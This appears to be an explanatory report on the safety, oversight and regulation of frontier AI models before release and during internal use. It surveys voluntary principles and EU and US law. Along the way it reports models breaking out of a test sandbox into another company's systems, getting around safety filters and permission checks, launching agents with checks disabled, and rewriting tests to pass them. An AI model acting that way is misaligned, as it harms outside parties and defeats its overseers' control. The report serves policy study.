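# Safety and human control of AI systems during research and development

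## What counts as research and development, and what can go wrong before release

The research and development stage of an AI model covers planning, training, testing and internal use before outsiders can use it. The rules and arguments about this stage mostly concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time. A few companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, build these models and have sole access to them for a while. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) reports about six months of internal use and testing for OpenAI's GPT-4, and at least six weeks for Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities that Anthropic announced in April 2026. During this period a model can already do most of what it can do after release, and sometimes more, because staff may be using a version without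 the public version's safeguards.

### From plan to release

Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, went through the usual steps. Planning such a model mostly means securing chips, data and labour, which now costs hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading system built from scratch, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts. Developers and hired data workers then collect the training material, remove duplicates and filter out harmful content. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), which accompanied the model, lists public web pages that the company's crawler program gathered, public and private datasets, and text that other AI models had generated, so earlier models contribute to a new one before its training starts.

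Pre-training, the first phase of training, is almost entirely automated. Tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months, feeding the model billions or trillions of examples and adjusting its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal connections act on one another. Anyone who has a copy of the weights has the model. Post-training, which turns the raw model into a usable assistant, involves more human work. Paid workers compare answers and mark the better one, and the training software rewards the model for similar answers. In mathematics and programming, a program can often check the answers instead. Developers alternate between training and testing until the model does what they want.

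During training, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model at particular points. Anthropic calls them snapshots. It also makes a "helpful-only" version without safeguards, which shows testers what the model can do without them. One training project therefore produces several models. Anthropic's published results describe the final snapshots unless it specifies otherwise, so a good result is weak evidence about a checkpoint that staff were using two months earlier.

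A safety evaluation tests whether a model has dangerous abilities or tendencies, or whether its safeguards work. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic ran most of these tests itself and brought in outside testers for others. It then compared the results with its capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which its policy calls for stronger protection. For instance, it judged that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, which crosses one threshold. It also judged that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel weapon, which would cross the next threshold. On that basis, it released the model with the same biological safeguards as the previous one.

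Internal use means that only the company's own staff and software work with the model. It may begin before the evaluations are complete, but some developers now require a test first. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company set up an evaluation of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developer intends) that could block internal use of its GPT-6 Astra model, and it monitored everything the model did during internal use, including its written reasoning. Anthropic also monitored internal use, and in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked, it found the model getting around safety filters or faulty permission checks to finish a user's task.

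Release begins when people outside the company get access, and the level of access can vary. Anthropic released the same weights in two forms. Fable 5.1 is available to everyone and has filters that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5.1 has looser filters and is available only to vetted people and organisations. Development also continues after release. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted a large training run on August 28, 2026, after holding back runs for future versions of Astra. OpenAI released the first version six days later.

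### Neither research nor product

The literature usually calls internal use "internal deployment". *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) defines it as making a system available only within the organisation that develops it. Kwon and Casper distinguish it from development proper, in which a tool exists but does no useful work yet. A model in internal use already does useful work but has no customers. They compare it with a released model on six points: safeguards, access, uses, visibility, boundaries and accountability.

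Before releasing a model, a company trains it to refuse harmful requests and adds filters and usage limits. Its own staff may work with a helpful-only version that complies with any request. The company knows its employees and controls the machines, so it accepts more risk in return for better performance.

Employees have more access to the model than outside users do. For example, they can rewrite its system prompt, the standing instructions that come before any user's request. The model can also have more access to the company's systems: it may read private code, write experimental code, start training runs and call on other AI systems. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) also consider models with permission to alter their own training or oversight, or that of their successors. They acknowledged in April 2025 that no public evidence showed which permissions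 companies actually gave. A little evidence has emerged since. For example, while monitoring Mythos 5.1, Anthropic found very rare cases in which the model launched helper agents with the permission checks disabled, so its environment must have allowed it to launch agents.

Developers also use unreleased models to help build the next model, whereas customers use released ones for letters, code and advice. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI had generated about 90% of the company's internal code, and OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's goal of creating a true automated AI researcher by March 2028. This role in development is the strongest reason for outsiders to care about internal use even where every released product is safe, because choices made inside the company determine what it will release later, and when.

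Outsiders can also find out less about an internal model than about a released one. Users can complain about a released model, journalists can cover it and independent researchers can study it without the company's approval, but they learn about an internal model only when the company decides to share information. Released versions also stay unchanged long enough for someone to test them, whereas engineers can continuously retrain an internal model, split it into variants and connect it to other systems. And if a company makes a bad decision about an internal model, the public is in no position to object.

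Models used inside a company don't always have fewer safeguards than released ones. Kwon and Casper's January 2026 claim about thinner safeguards is mainly about refusals and filters, which protect against people who misuse a model. Protection against misbehaviour by the model itself can be stronger inside the company. When OpenAI released Astra, it added monitoring for such behaviour to the public service and described that system as a parallel to the one it already ran internally, though this is one company's account of its own practice.

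Internal use is still hard to classify. An engineer who has an unreleased model repair the company's training code is both using the model for work and testing it. Kwon and Casper point out that people can go from experimenting with a model to relying on it every day without ever deploying it at a single, identifiable moment. A research exemption, a clause that excludes research, testing or development from a law's scope, has to draw a line somewhere between experiment and everyday reliance.

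### What can go wrong

An AI model can be stolen before release. A foreign intelligence service, for example, could copy the model's weights and train away its refusals, obtaining it for far less than the developer spent. Acharya and Delaney, in *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, think the industry's current security is probably too weak against attackers of that class. Delaney and colleagues note that an internal model is probably no easier to steal than a released one, and may be harder. It is a special target because it can be much more capable than any model the thief could rent.

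Insiders, including contractors, can misuse an AI system without breaking in because they already have access. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) first reported, based on documents and an unnamed source, that a handful of people in a private online forum got into Claude Mythos on the day Anthropic announced its limited release. Fortune (2026) reported that one member of the group was a third-party contractor, which was part of how the group gained access.

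A test can also harm people who have nothing to do with it. Developers test their models' hacking skills in a sandbox, a computing space that is supposed to have no connection to other systems. In July 2026 the testing firm Irregular notified OpenAI that one sandbox had been open to the internet by mistake, and that the fictional target in one exercise shared its name with a real domain. The best-known case became public the same month, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a sandbox and into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face (Kahn and Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI models secretly broke out of a secure test*).

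Loss of control means that an AI system acts against its developer's intentions and people cannot promptly stop or correct it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term more narrowly, for systems outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a milder case. A model for very long tasks took unwanted actions, and OpenAI paused internal access and later restored it under closer monitoring. The case meets neither definition because the pause worked, but it is a warning because the company's earlier tests had missed the problem.

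Faults can also pass from one model to the next. The clearest example so far comes from OpenAI, which unknowingly gave high rewards to metaphors about goblins and similar creatures while training a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT. That personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. The habit then spread to responses where nobody had asked for the personality. A likely cause, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026), is that developers reuse a model's outputs as training material, so a habit from one round of training is taught again in the next. GPT-5.5 had begun training before staff found the cause, and it had the habit too. A flaw in how a model writes security code could spread the same way and would be harder to notice. Acharya and Delaney also worry that a model could deliberately corrupt the training of its successors.

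These risks overlap. Delaney and colleagues point out that a rogue employee and a rogue model could each copy the weights, sabotage research or help with an attack, so a safeguard that monitors only one of them leaves the other free to do these things.

### Who writes the rules, and what force they have

The documents that govern this stage differ in who writes them and in what happens to someone who ignores them.

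| Kind of document | Who writes it | What force it has |
|---|---|---|
| Soft-law principles | Governments, international bodies, researchers or companies, often together | No court or regulator enforces them; a signatory that breaks them risks its reputation |
| Company policies | The developer | The company applies them to itself and can rewrite them, unless a statute holds it to them |
| Codes of practice | Experts and officials, with input from companies | Signing is voluntary; a signatory gets an agreed way to comply with a statute |
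| Statutes | Legislatures | Regulators and courts enforce them |
| Ethics rules | Universities, funders, professional bodies and governments | A committee can refuse or suspend a project; its reach depends on the employer, funder or law behind it |
| Treaties | States | They bind the states that ratify them, and usually reach companies through national law |

In practice, the kinds build on each other. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 16 AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, a soft-law agreement in which they promised to assess risks before release and, as appropriate, before and during training. Many have since written company policies on this, and 12 companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Two statutes then gave such policies some legal weight. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require large developers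 to describe how they manage risk, including risk from internal use, and to do what they have described. Delaney and colleagues identify a weakness in both laws, which set no minimum standard for the plan. Each company therefore decides how strict a plan the state can hold it to.

Europe has a similar chain. The EU's AI Act is a statute, and a code of practice sets out measures that developers of general-purpose models may use to comply with it. The code applies only to developers that sign it, but the others must still show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) do not bind developers, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. But the Commission enforces this part of the Act and has announced that it will follow the interpretation in the guidelines, so a company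 that disregards them takes a real legal risk.

A document's legal rank is therefore a poor guide to what it does about an unreleased model. Three questions are more useful. The first is how the developer evaluates safety, including which checkpoint it tests, how early it tests, and what happens if the result is bad. The second is what reviewers on an ethics committee, in a government office or at an outside testing firm learn, given that the developer initially holds almost all the information. The third is who can approve, limit and stop the experiment, and whether that person would find out in time to act.

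## Voluntary principles for AI researchers and developers

Five non-binding texts from 2017 to 2024 set out what people who build AI should do. Researchers signed the first, expert committees in Japan and China wrote the next two, and the last two address frontier AI companies. The wording became firmer over time, from "pay attention to" in the Japanese text to "commit not to" in the Seoul text. But whether anyone could detect a breach depends mostly on what each text says developers should do or avoid.

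### Principles for a research community

The Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) are 23 short statements from a conference of AI researchers. The institute is a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, and 5,720 people have signed the principles. Two of the principles are that researchers should foster "cooperation, trust, and transparency" and that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Under the safety principle, AI systems should be safe "throughout their operational lifetime", and verifiably so where that is feasible. That lifetime presumably begins when a system is put into use, so the principle may not cover a model that is still being trained. Under the human control principle, people should choose "how and whether to delegate decisions to AI systems". It does not cover how to supervise or stop a system once they have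 delegated.

Principle 22 is stricter. Systems designed to improve or copy themselves, in a way that could rapidly increase their quality or number, "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". Only three of the 23 principles contain the word "must". But Principle 22 defines none of its terms, so a company could argue that a model which helps its staff write training code is not "designed" to improve itself.

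Conn (2017) asked researchers and ethicists about the research culture principle for *Safe Artificial Intelligence May Start with Collaboration*, an article on the institute's website. Everyone agreed with the principle, and their doubts were mostly about putting it into practice. The Harvard professor Joshua Greene thought the timing mattered most, because a field should settle its norms "before anyone has a strong incentive to do otherwise". Susan Craw of Robert Gordon University expected the principle to work better in universities than in companies, which compete. John Havens, who ran an ethics initiative at the engineering body IEEE, asked what a culture of cooperation and trust meant and wanted a next step.

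Nobody checks whether signatories follow the Asilomar principles. California's legislature adopted a resolution supporting them but did not provide for enforcement, according to *California ACR 96 Asilomar AI Principles 2023* (2023), an entry in the AGORA archive of AI policy texts. Even the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on 37 indicators, does not measure compliance with the principles.

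### Japan's guidelines and the closed laboratory

That same summer, on July 28, 2017, a group of experts advising Japan's communications ministry, the Conference toward AI Network Society, published a longer text specifically for developers, the *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions*. Japan had introduced principles for AI development at a meeting of G7 ministers the year before. The drafting committee included professors, lawyers, and managers from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Fujitsu. It described the guidelines as "non-binding soft law" and thought regulation inappropriate while the technology was still developing.

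The nine principles are collaboration, transparency, controllability, safety, security, privacy, ethics, user assistance and accountability. Some are narrower than their names suggest. Collaboration is mainly about making AI systems work with one another. Safety concerns harm to life, body or property "through actuators or other devices". Actuators are the parts that move a machine, so the principle mostly fits robots. Transparency means paying attention to whether people can verify a system's inputs and outputs and explain its judgments, and a footnote rules out any demand for source code or training data. Controllability is the most relevant principle for a language model that breaks into another company's computers.

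The comment on that principle says developers should try to verify and validate a system in advance, checking both its formal consistency (verification) and whether it is right in substance (validation). One way is to experiment in a closed space, such as a laboratory or a secure sandbox, before practical use. Developers should also consider whether supervision through monitoring or warnings would work, and whether they could shut the system down, disconnect it from networks or repair it. The supervisor can be a person or another "trustworthy" AI system. These recommendations apply only as far as the technology allows.

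A footnote gives two examples of what such a risk assessment should look for. A system that keeps learning in use may start to behave in ways its developer did not intend. A system may also engage in reward hacking, which means formally achieving its goal but missing the developer's intent. For instance, a coding model that has to make a program pass its tests could rewrite the tests. The drafters cited *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and others. Reward hacking is a risk of training itself, so the government committee was right to include it, and 2017 was early to do so.

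The guidelines cover development once a system connects to a network, but not development within closed spaces, such as laboratories or sandboxes "in which security is sufficiently ensured". This excludes much of the stage at which a developer would look for guidance. The stated reasons include academic freedom and "the magnitude of the impact on society", which presumably means that a sealed experiment can do little harm to outsiders. The guidelines therefore offer no guidance on how to run experiments in closed spaces, although they recommend them.

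The exclusion also depends on whether the sandbox is secure enough. OpenAI's models broke out of a sandbox in July 2026, so its security was evidently insufficient, and on a plain reading the guidelines would have covered that experiment from the start. But OpenAI would have learned this only when the models escaped. Until then, it could have concluded in good faith that the guidelines did not apply.

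The drafters set up no body to check compliance. They wanted to give the G7 and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, something to discuss, years before Japan had a law on AI. Japan returned to the subject in 2023, when it chaired the G7.

### China's eight principles

In June 2019 China's National Governance Committee for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence published its *Governance Principles for the New Generation Artificial Intelligence* (2019). Several of the eight principles are broad social aims, such as harmony, fairness and shared development. The principle on safety and controllability is the most relevant to research and development. Under it, developers should continuously improve the transparency, reliability and controllability of AI systems, and make them "easier to audit and monitor". The principle sets no minimum standard, so a developer could comply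 by making each system slightly more controllable than the last.

The principle of shared responsibility includes researchers alongside developers and users, and calls for accountability mechanisms that make clear who is responsible for what. Another principle, agile governance, calls for continuous research into the risks of more advanced AI. It also extends the principles to the whole lifecycle of AI "products and services", so it is unclear whether they cover experimental models. The text does not specify an inspector or any penalties. In 2026 China issued separate measures on ethics review.

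### Promises for frontier developers

Under Japan's presidency in 2023, the G7 countries agreed on two texts for organisations that build the most advanced AI. The *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* contain 11 principles. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* sets out 11 corresponding actions in more detail. Both are intended for use "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed" rules.

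Much of the added detail concerns the time before release. Testing should take place in "secure environments" and at several "checkpoints", meaning stages in a system's life rather than saved copies of a model. Organisations "commit to devote attention" to a list of risks, including models that copy themselves or train other models. They should also store model weights securely, limit access to them, and run a programme to detect insider threats. But the code's public transparency reports cover "new significant releases", so a company that keeps a model for its own use does not have to publish one.

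Also in 2023, before hosting the first AI safety summit, the British government published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety*, a list of possible practices. It noted that a high-risk system can do harm without being released, if it leaks, if someone steals it, or "during internal deployment". One practice was to set risk thresholds in advance and prepare to pause development if a model reached a threshold before the agreed safeguards were ready. The government stressed that it was not "suggesting or mandating" any particular combination of practices.

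Seven months later, 16 companies made similar promises in *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the UK government published on May 21, 2024. AGORA reproduces the text under the same title (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. In it, the company would define thresholds at which severe risks become intolerable, explain how it would stay below them, and describe what it would do if a model reached one. Signatories also promised security controls for unreleased model weights. In the extreme case, they "commit not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

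The promise in paragraph IV is the strongest in the five texts because it covers development as well as release, but it has two weaknesses. First, each company sets its own thresholds, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government. Second, the preamble allows the companies' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", to evolve with the science, provided they explain the changes publicly. A company could therefore loosen the promise, publish its reasons and argue that it had kept its word.

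### Who checks

Of the five texts, only the Hiroshima code has an official reporting system. The system opened on February 7, 2025, and its first round produced 25 reports, according to the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*. The Future of Life Institute found substantive reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, and none from Meta, xAI or Mistral. The Chinese companies in the institute's index were not based in a G7 country.

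The OECD publishes the reports under rules set out in its *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*. Staff check that the organisation is in an eligible country, that it has answered every question and that its links work, but they "will not assess or verify the substance", so a place on the OECD's list does not certify compliance. The OECD may remove an organisation whose conduct does not match its report, but an employee, a journalist or a rival would probably have to reveal the mismatch.

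The OECD (2026) launched a new version on May 28, 2026. It is simpler to fill in and has separate questions for model developers, application developers and organisations that use AI. More than 50 organisations pledged to complete it, including OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral, a preparatory school and RATP, the Paris transport operator. The change brings in many more participants, but few of them train frontier models.

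No official body tracks compliance with the Seoul commitments, so private organisations do. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, counted 20 signatories by December 2025, including four that joined after the summit. Twelve companies had published a safety policy, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six signatories that had not: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The other two, IBM and Samsung, had published related material. The Future of Life Institute found that Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had no framework by June 2026, more than a year after the deadline.

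Whether Google broke its voluntary commitments when it released Gemini 2.5 Pro is harder to establish than whether a company missed a deadline. Google released the model in 2025 without a model card, the document in which it usually reports safety information. In April, Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Fortune (2025) that Google had promised such reports, including through its pledge to follow the Hiroshima code. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reported that 60 lawmakers signed an open letter in August accusing the company of breaking the Seoul commitments. The activist group PauseAI (2025) published the letter. Google DeepMind told TIME that it was fulfilling its commitments and that the UK's AI Security Institute was among those that had tested its models.

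Both sides could cite the text to support their position, and no one was responsible for deciding which was right. Signatories promise to report a model's capabilities publicly, but the text sets no deadline for doing so after a release. They may also withhold information if publishing it would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society.

### What would count as a breach

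The table takes one provision from each text and describes conduct that would break it.

| Text | Provision | What a breach would look like |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar, 2017 | Self-improving systems "must be subject to strict safety and control measures" | A team lets a model redesign its own training with no controls at all |
| Japan's draft guidelines, 2017 | "Developers should pay attention to the controllability of AI systems" | A developer never considers whether it could stop its system |
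| China's principles, 2019 | Developers "should strictly abide by laws" and by ethical principles, standards and social norms | A developer breaks a law, for which it may face a penalty anyway |
| Hiroshima code, 2023 | Testing "should take place in secure environments" | A developer tests hacking skills in a sandbox with an open internet connection |
| Seoul commitments, 2024 | Companies undertake to publish a safety framework by the summit in France | The summit takes place and the company has published nothing |

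A principle that asks developers to "pay attention to" controllability is almost impossible to breach, because a single meeting on the subject would satisfy it. "Should" is firmer in tone, but its force depends on the rest of the sentence. The code says only that an environment "should" be secure, but an engineer can check whether it is. The sandbox that the testing firm Irregular found open to the internet in July 2026 would fail on any ordinary reading. Elsewhere in the same code, organisations "commit to devote attention" to dangerous capabilities, which is Japan's wording with a stronger verb in front.

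"Commit to" means more in the Seoul commitments because it is tied to a specific document and a deadline. The promise not to develop a model beyond the threshold is much more serious and much harder to check. An outsider would need to know the threshold, how the model performed and whether the company's safeguards worked, and the company holds most of that information.

### The dispute over soft law

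One argument for soft law is speed, since a voluntary text does not need parliamentary approval and can be revised as the technology changes. The latest British example took about two months. On December 4, 2026, LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft had agreed to ten "Dumfries House Principles". Negotiations had begun after a meeting with King Charles III in Scotland.

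Soft law also puts less pressure on academic freedom, which the Japanese drafters wanted to respect while reducing risk. They said their guidelines cover "all developers", including anyone who does research using AI systems, because the guidelines are not binding. A statute with the same reach would expose a doctoral student and a large company to the same penalties unless it included exemptions.

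Soft law can also give people in different countries a common vocabulary. No single legislature governs all the Seoul signatories, which include companies from China, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates. The idea of setting a threshold in advance went from the British menu into the Seoul text, and METR points to similar provisions in the EU's code of practice and California's SB 53. This is good evidence that soft law can influence later statutes, although legislators may have borrowed from threshold policies that some companies had before Seoul.

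Critics say voluntary principles are too vague to bind anyone, and that companies ignore even the clear parts when it suits them. At the first summit, four developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. Computer Weekly's *16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cited a Politico report that, about six months later, three of them had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access. The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally, in some cases because a competitor might not pause too. The institute campaigns for stricter rules, but it names the policies, so anyone can compare the versions.

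One defense of voluntary principles is that a norm can work without a penalty. The researcher Shahar Avin told Conn in 2017 that AI researchers were in such demand that they could hold their employers to good practice. In the same article, the philosopher Susan Schneider supported setting guidelines so that others would feel they had to follow them, though she wanted regulators for those who resisted. The Seoul record partly supports this defense, since twelve companies published policies and the lawmakers who wrote to Google had a promise to quote. But publishing a policy requires little sacrifice, and the retreat on pausing suggests that companies stop following the norm when keeping it would mean falling behind a rival.

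The other defence of soft law is that it is a first step. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the Seoul commitments but said they would "obviously have to be accompanied by other regulatory measures", Tech Monitor reported. This is the better defence because the texts, though weak, can serve as a first step, but it fails if governments go no further.

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, took it to mean that the country would stick to self-regulation. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, called it in many ways a positive step that left other questions unanswered. According to the Free Press Journal's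 *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*, the accord combines controls on models with internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, and leaves room for federal legislation later. The audits could make the most difference, because an auditor with enough access could compare a company's promises with its conduct, which the OECD's staff do not do.

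## Which unreleased models the rules cover

A research exemption can define the exempt work by where it happens, what it is for, or when it takes place. Japan's 2017 guidelines exempted work in closed laboratories with sufficient security. The EU AI Act defines exempt work by purpose in one clause and by timing in another. California and New York rely mainly on model size. Their laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of compute, measured as the total number of arithmetic operations used in training.

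All of these tests are hard to apply to an unreleased frontier model, because staff may evaluate the model and rely on it at the same time, and it may never have a launch date to mark the end of the research.

### The two exemptions in the EU AI Act

Both exemptions are in *Article 2* of the EU AI Act. Paragraph 6 exempts any system or model "specifically developed and put into service" only for scientific research and development. Paragraph 8 exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before a company places it on the market or puts it into service. Other EU law still applies to that activity, and this second exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions". *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, left both paragraphs unchanged.

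Paragraph 6 can exempt a system for its whole life, while paragraph 8 exempts only the work done before someone starts to use the result. The reasons are in the EU AI Act's recitals, introductory paragraphs that help courts interpret a law but are not binding by themselves. Recital 25 cites freedom of science and distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research, which is exempt only until the system goes on the market or into service. Under the same recital, any other AI system that people use for research stays within scope, so a commercial chatbot does not become exempt because a chemist uses it to read papers.

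The Act does not define scientific research. Pistillo (2026), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, looks for a definition in REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which also treats scientific and product-oriented research differently. Under REACH, scientific research takes place under controlled conditions and uses less than one tonne of a substance a year. Product-oriented research can involve a pilot plant or full-scale production. Pistillo takes two tests from this, the scale of the work and its purpose. "Model organisms", which are models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study the fault, would count as scientific research on both tests, as would small networks built to show how a model computes its answers. Work on using chips more efficiently, or on fixing weaknesses in a company's training process, would count as product-oriented.

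The comparison gives sensible results in these examples, but courts don't have to use it. Pistillo concedes that the Large Hadron Collider is scientific despite being much larger than laboratory scale, and that the EU's data protection law counts technological development and privately funded research as scientific. A company would prefer that definition. Purpose is also hard to determine because it can change over time. A study of a new learning method may be pure science until the company uses the method to train its next model.

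Uncertainty about the research exemptions affects people who work outside frontier AI. Interoperable Europe, an EU website for public administrations, reported that the Commission would develop guidance on the Act during 2026 and that stakeholders wanted the exemptions clarified. EOC's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* mentions pre-clinical research and product development as areas where stakeholders needed help.

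### Does "own use" include a company's internal model?

The main argument for covering internal use rests on the Act's definition of "putting into service". It means supplying an AI system for first use to a deployer (anyone who uses a system under their own authority), or "for own use in the Union", for its intended purpose. Pistillo first made the argument in a December 2025 paper for Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. It has four premises:

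1. A company that develops an AI system and puts it into service under its own name is a provider, wherever the company is based.
2. Putting a system into service includes supplying it for the company's own use in the Union.
3. To supply a system is to make it available, and a company can make a system available to its own staff.
4. The definition of an AI system does not distinguish between users inside and outside the company.

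A developer that gives its staff in the EU an internal AI system has therefore put that system into service, so the Act applies. Premises 1, 2 and 4 closely follow the Act's text. Premise 3 is an inference, since the Act does not define "supply", but it is a safe one because "own use" would mean very little if a company could not supply itself. The main limit on the conclusion is the phrase "in the Union", so the argument does not cover a system used only by engineers in San Francisco.

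The duties that matter most for a frontier developer under the EU AI Act concern models rather than systems. A model is essentially the weights, while a system adds an interface, tools and permissions. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce systemic risk, including loss of control. For those models, Article 2 mentions only placing them on the market, not putting them into service. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. The legal commentator Zhang Ying, in 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), concludes that the Act has a structural gap because its drafters had a finished product in mind.

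Pistillo's answer depends on Recital 97, which says that a model should count as placed on the market if its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. Frontier companies nearly always build a model into a system before staff use the model for real work, because a model with no access to code or computers cannot do much. So once the system is in service inside the company, the Act covers the model too.

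This half of the case is weaker because it relies on Recital 97 to stretch the ordinary meaning of "placed on the market". Elsewhere in the paper, Pistillo rejects a generous reading of the research exemption because a recital cannot override an article. A company could make the same objection to using Recital 97. Pistillo would probably reply that a recital may still clarify an article's meaning, and the Act's definition of making something available on the market does include supplying it free of charge for use in a commercial activity.

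Recital 97 also contains an exception, which Pistillo mentions only in a footnote. The duties for models do not apply when a company uses its own model for "purely internal processes" that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. A developer could argue that a coding assistant for its own engineers qualifies. But the recital adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties, which probably defeats the argument for a frontier model.

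A bolder reading treats any use in the provider's own business as placing a model on the market. The Commission's guidelines give this reading some support because their examples include a model "used for internal processes". Pistillo admits that it would remove most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service, and legislators presumably meant the two terms to differ.

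Pistillo also argues against excluding internal general-purpose models because the Act would then apply to a narrow, fairly weak internal system but not to the developer's most capable model. That would be odd but not impossible, since legislators did choose lighter duties for models than for high-risk systems.

Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that a model is out of scope because it stays in-house. Andrš starts from the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, in which an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role, according to OpenAI's technical report. The incident makes the question of scope urgent, but it is evidence about what the law ought to cover and does not help to interpret the words "placed on the market".

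A company could counter that internal use is part of development and so exempt under paragraph 8. Pistillo replies that the paragraph covers only the time before a system is put into service, and that using it internally puts it into service. Which work is exempt before then is less clear. In its summary of the December paper, Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025) put planning, pre-training and post-training outside the Act. The 2026 version is more cautious and says the exemption may cover only some of these stages.

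The Commission told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that duties for advanced models run "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". If a model eventually goes on sale, its provider must therefore manage its risks while it is still in training. The statement leaves open whether the duties apply to a model that the company never sells. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that there was no clear consensus on how the AI Office, which enforces these duties, could use its powers on models still in testing. The office can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, but it cannot recall one that was never on the market.

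There is therefore a good case that the rules cover internal systems used by staff in the EU. The case that they also cover the models inside those systems is plausible, but a company with a large legal budget would have serious arguments against it.

### California and New York name internal use

California's SB 53 mentions internal use directly, which avoids most of the dispute over whether a company places a model on the market by using it internally. Like the EU Act, it has a term for release, "deploy", which means making a frontier model available to a third party. But large developers must plan for risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight, whether or not they release the model. New York's RAISE Act has nearly identical provisions.

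Kwon and Casper find a different problem in both laws. A large developer must review its risk assessments when it decides to deploy a model or "use it extensively internally", but neither law defines "extensively". It could refer to the number of users, the length of time, how far the model is connected to company systems, or how much staff rely on its output. Suppose 20 engineers try a new checkpoint for two weeks, and 2,000 use it daily by the end of the following month. The use is surely extensive by then, but neither law defines the point at which it became extensive, and the company will be the first to judge.

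The word "extensively" weakens the rules less than Kwon and Casper suggest. By their own account of the statutes, it qualifies the duty to review assessments before a decision, but not the duty to have a method for assessing internal risks. Its vagueness can delay a review, perhaps until it is too late to be useful, but the law still covers the model.

RAISE also covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New York state". A company with no staff, customers or computers there could fall outside it, although the words "in part" make that unlikely for a large developer.

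Kwon and Casper show a gap in the proposed federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which senators introduced in September 2025 and which defines deployment only as letting a system out of the developer's custody. The bill would oblige developers to hand over code and weights on request, even for an internal system. But it would enforce that duty by banning non-compliant deployment, and the ban could never apply to a model that stays in the company. By contrast, Illinois's new AI safety law names development itself as a trigger, according to 虎嗅网, though its main disclosure duties still begin with deployment.

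### Coverage by training compute

In the EU, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. A provider can contest this presumption, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. Secure Privacy, a vendor of compliance software, estimates that roughly 5 to 15 providers worldwide have models above the threshold. *Are You a GPAI Model Provider?* (2025), a guide by the law firm Weil, explains that compute also helps determine whether a model is general-purpose. The Commission's figure for that is 10²³ operations.

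California and New York define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Officials in either state cannot designate a smaller model as one.

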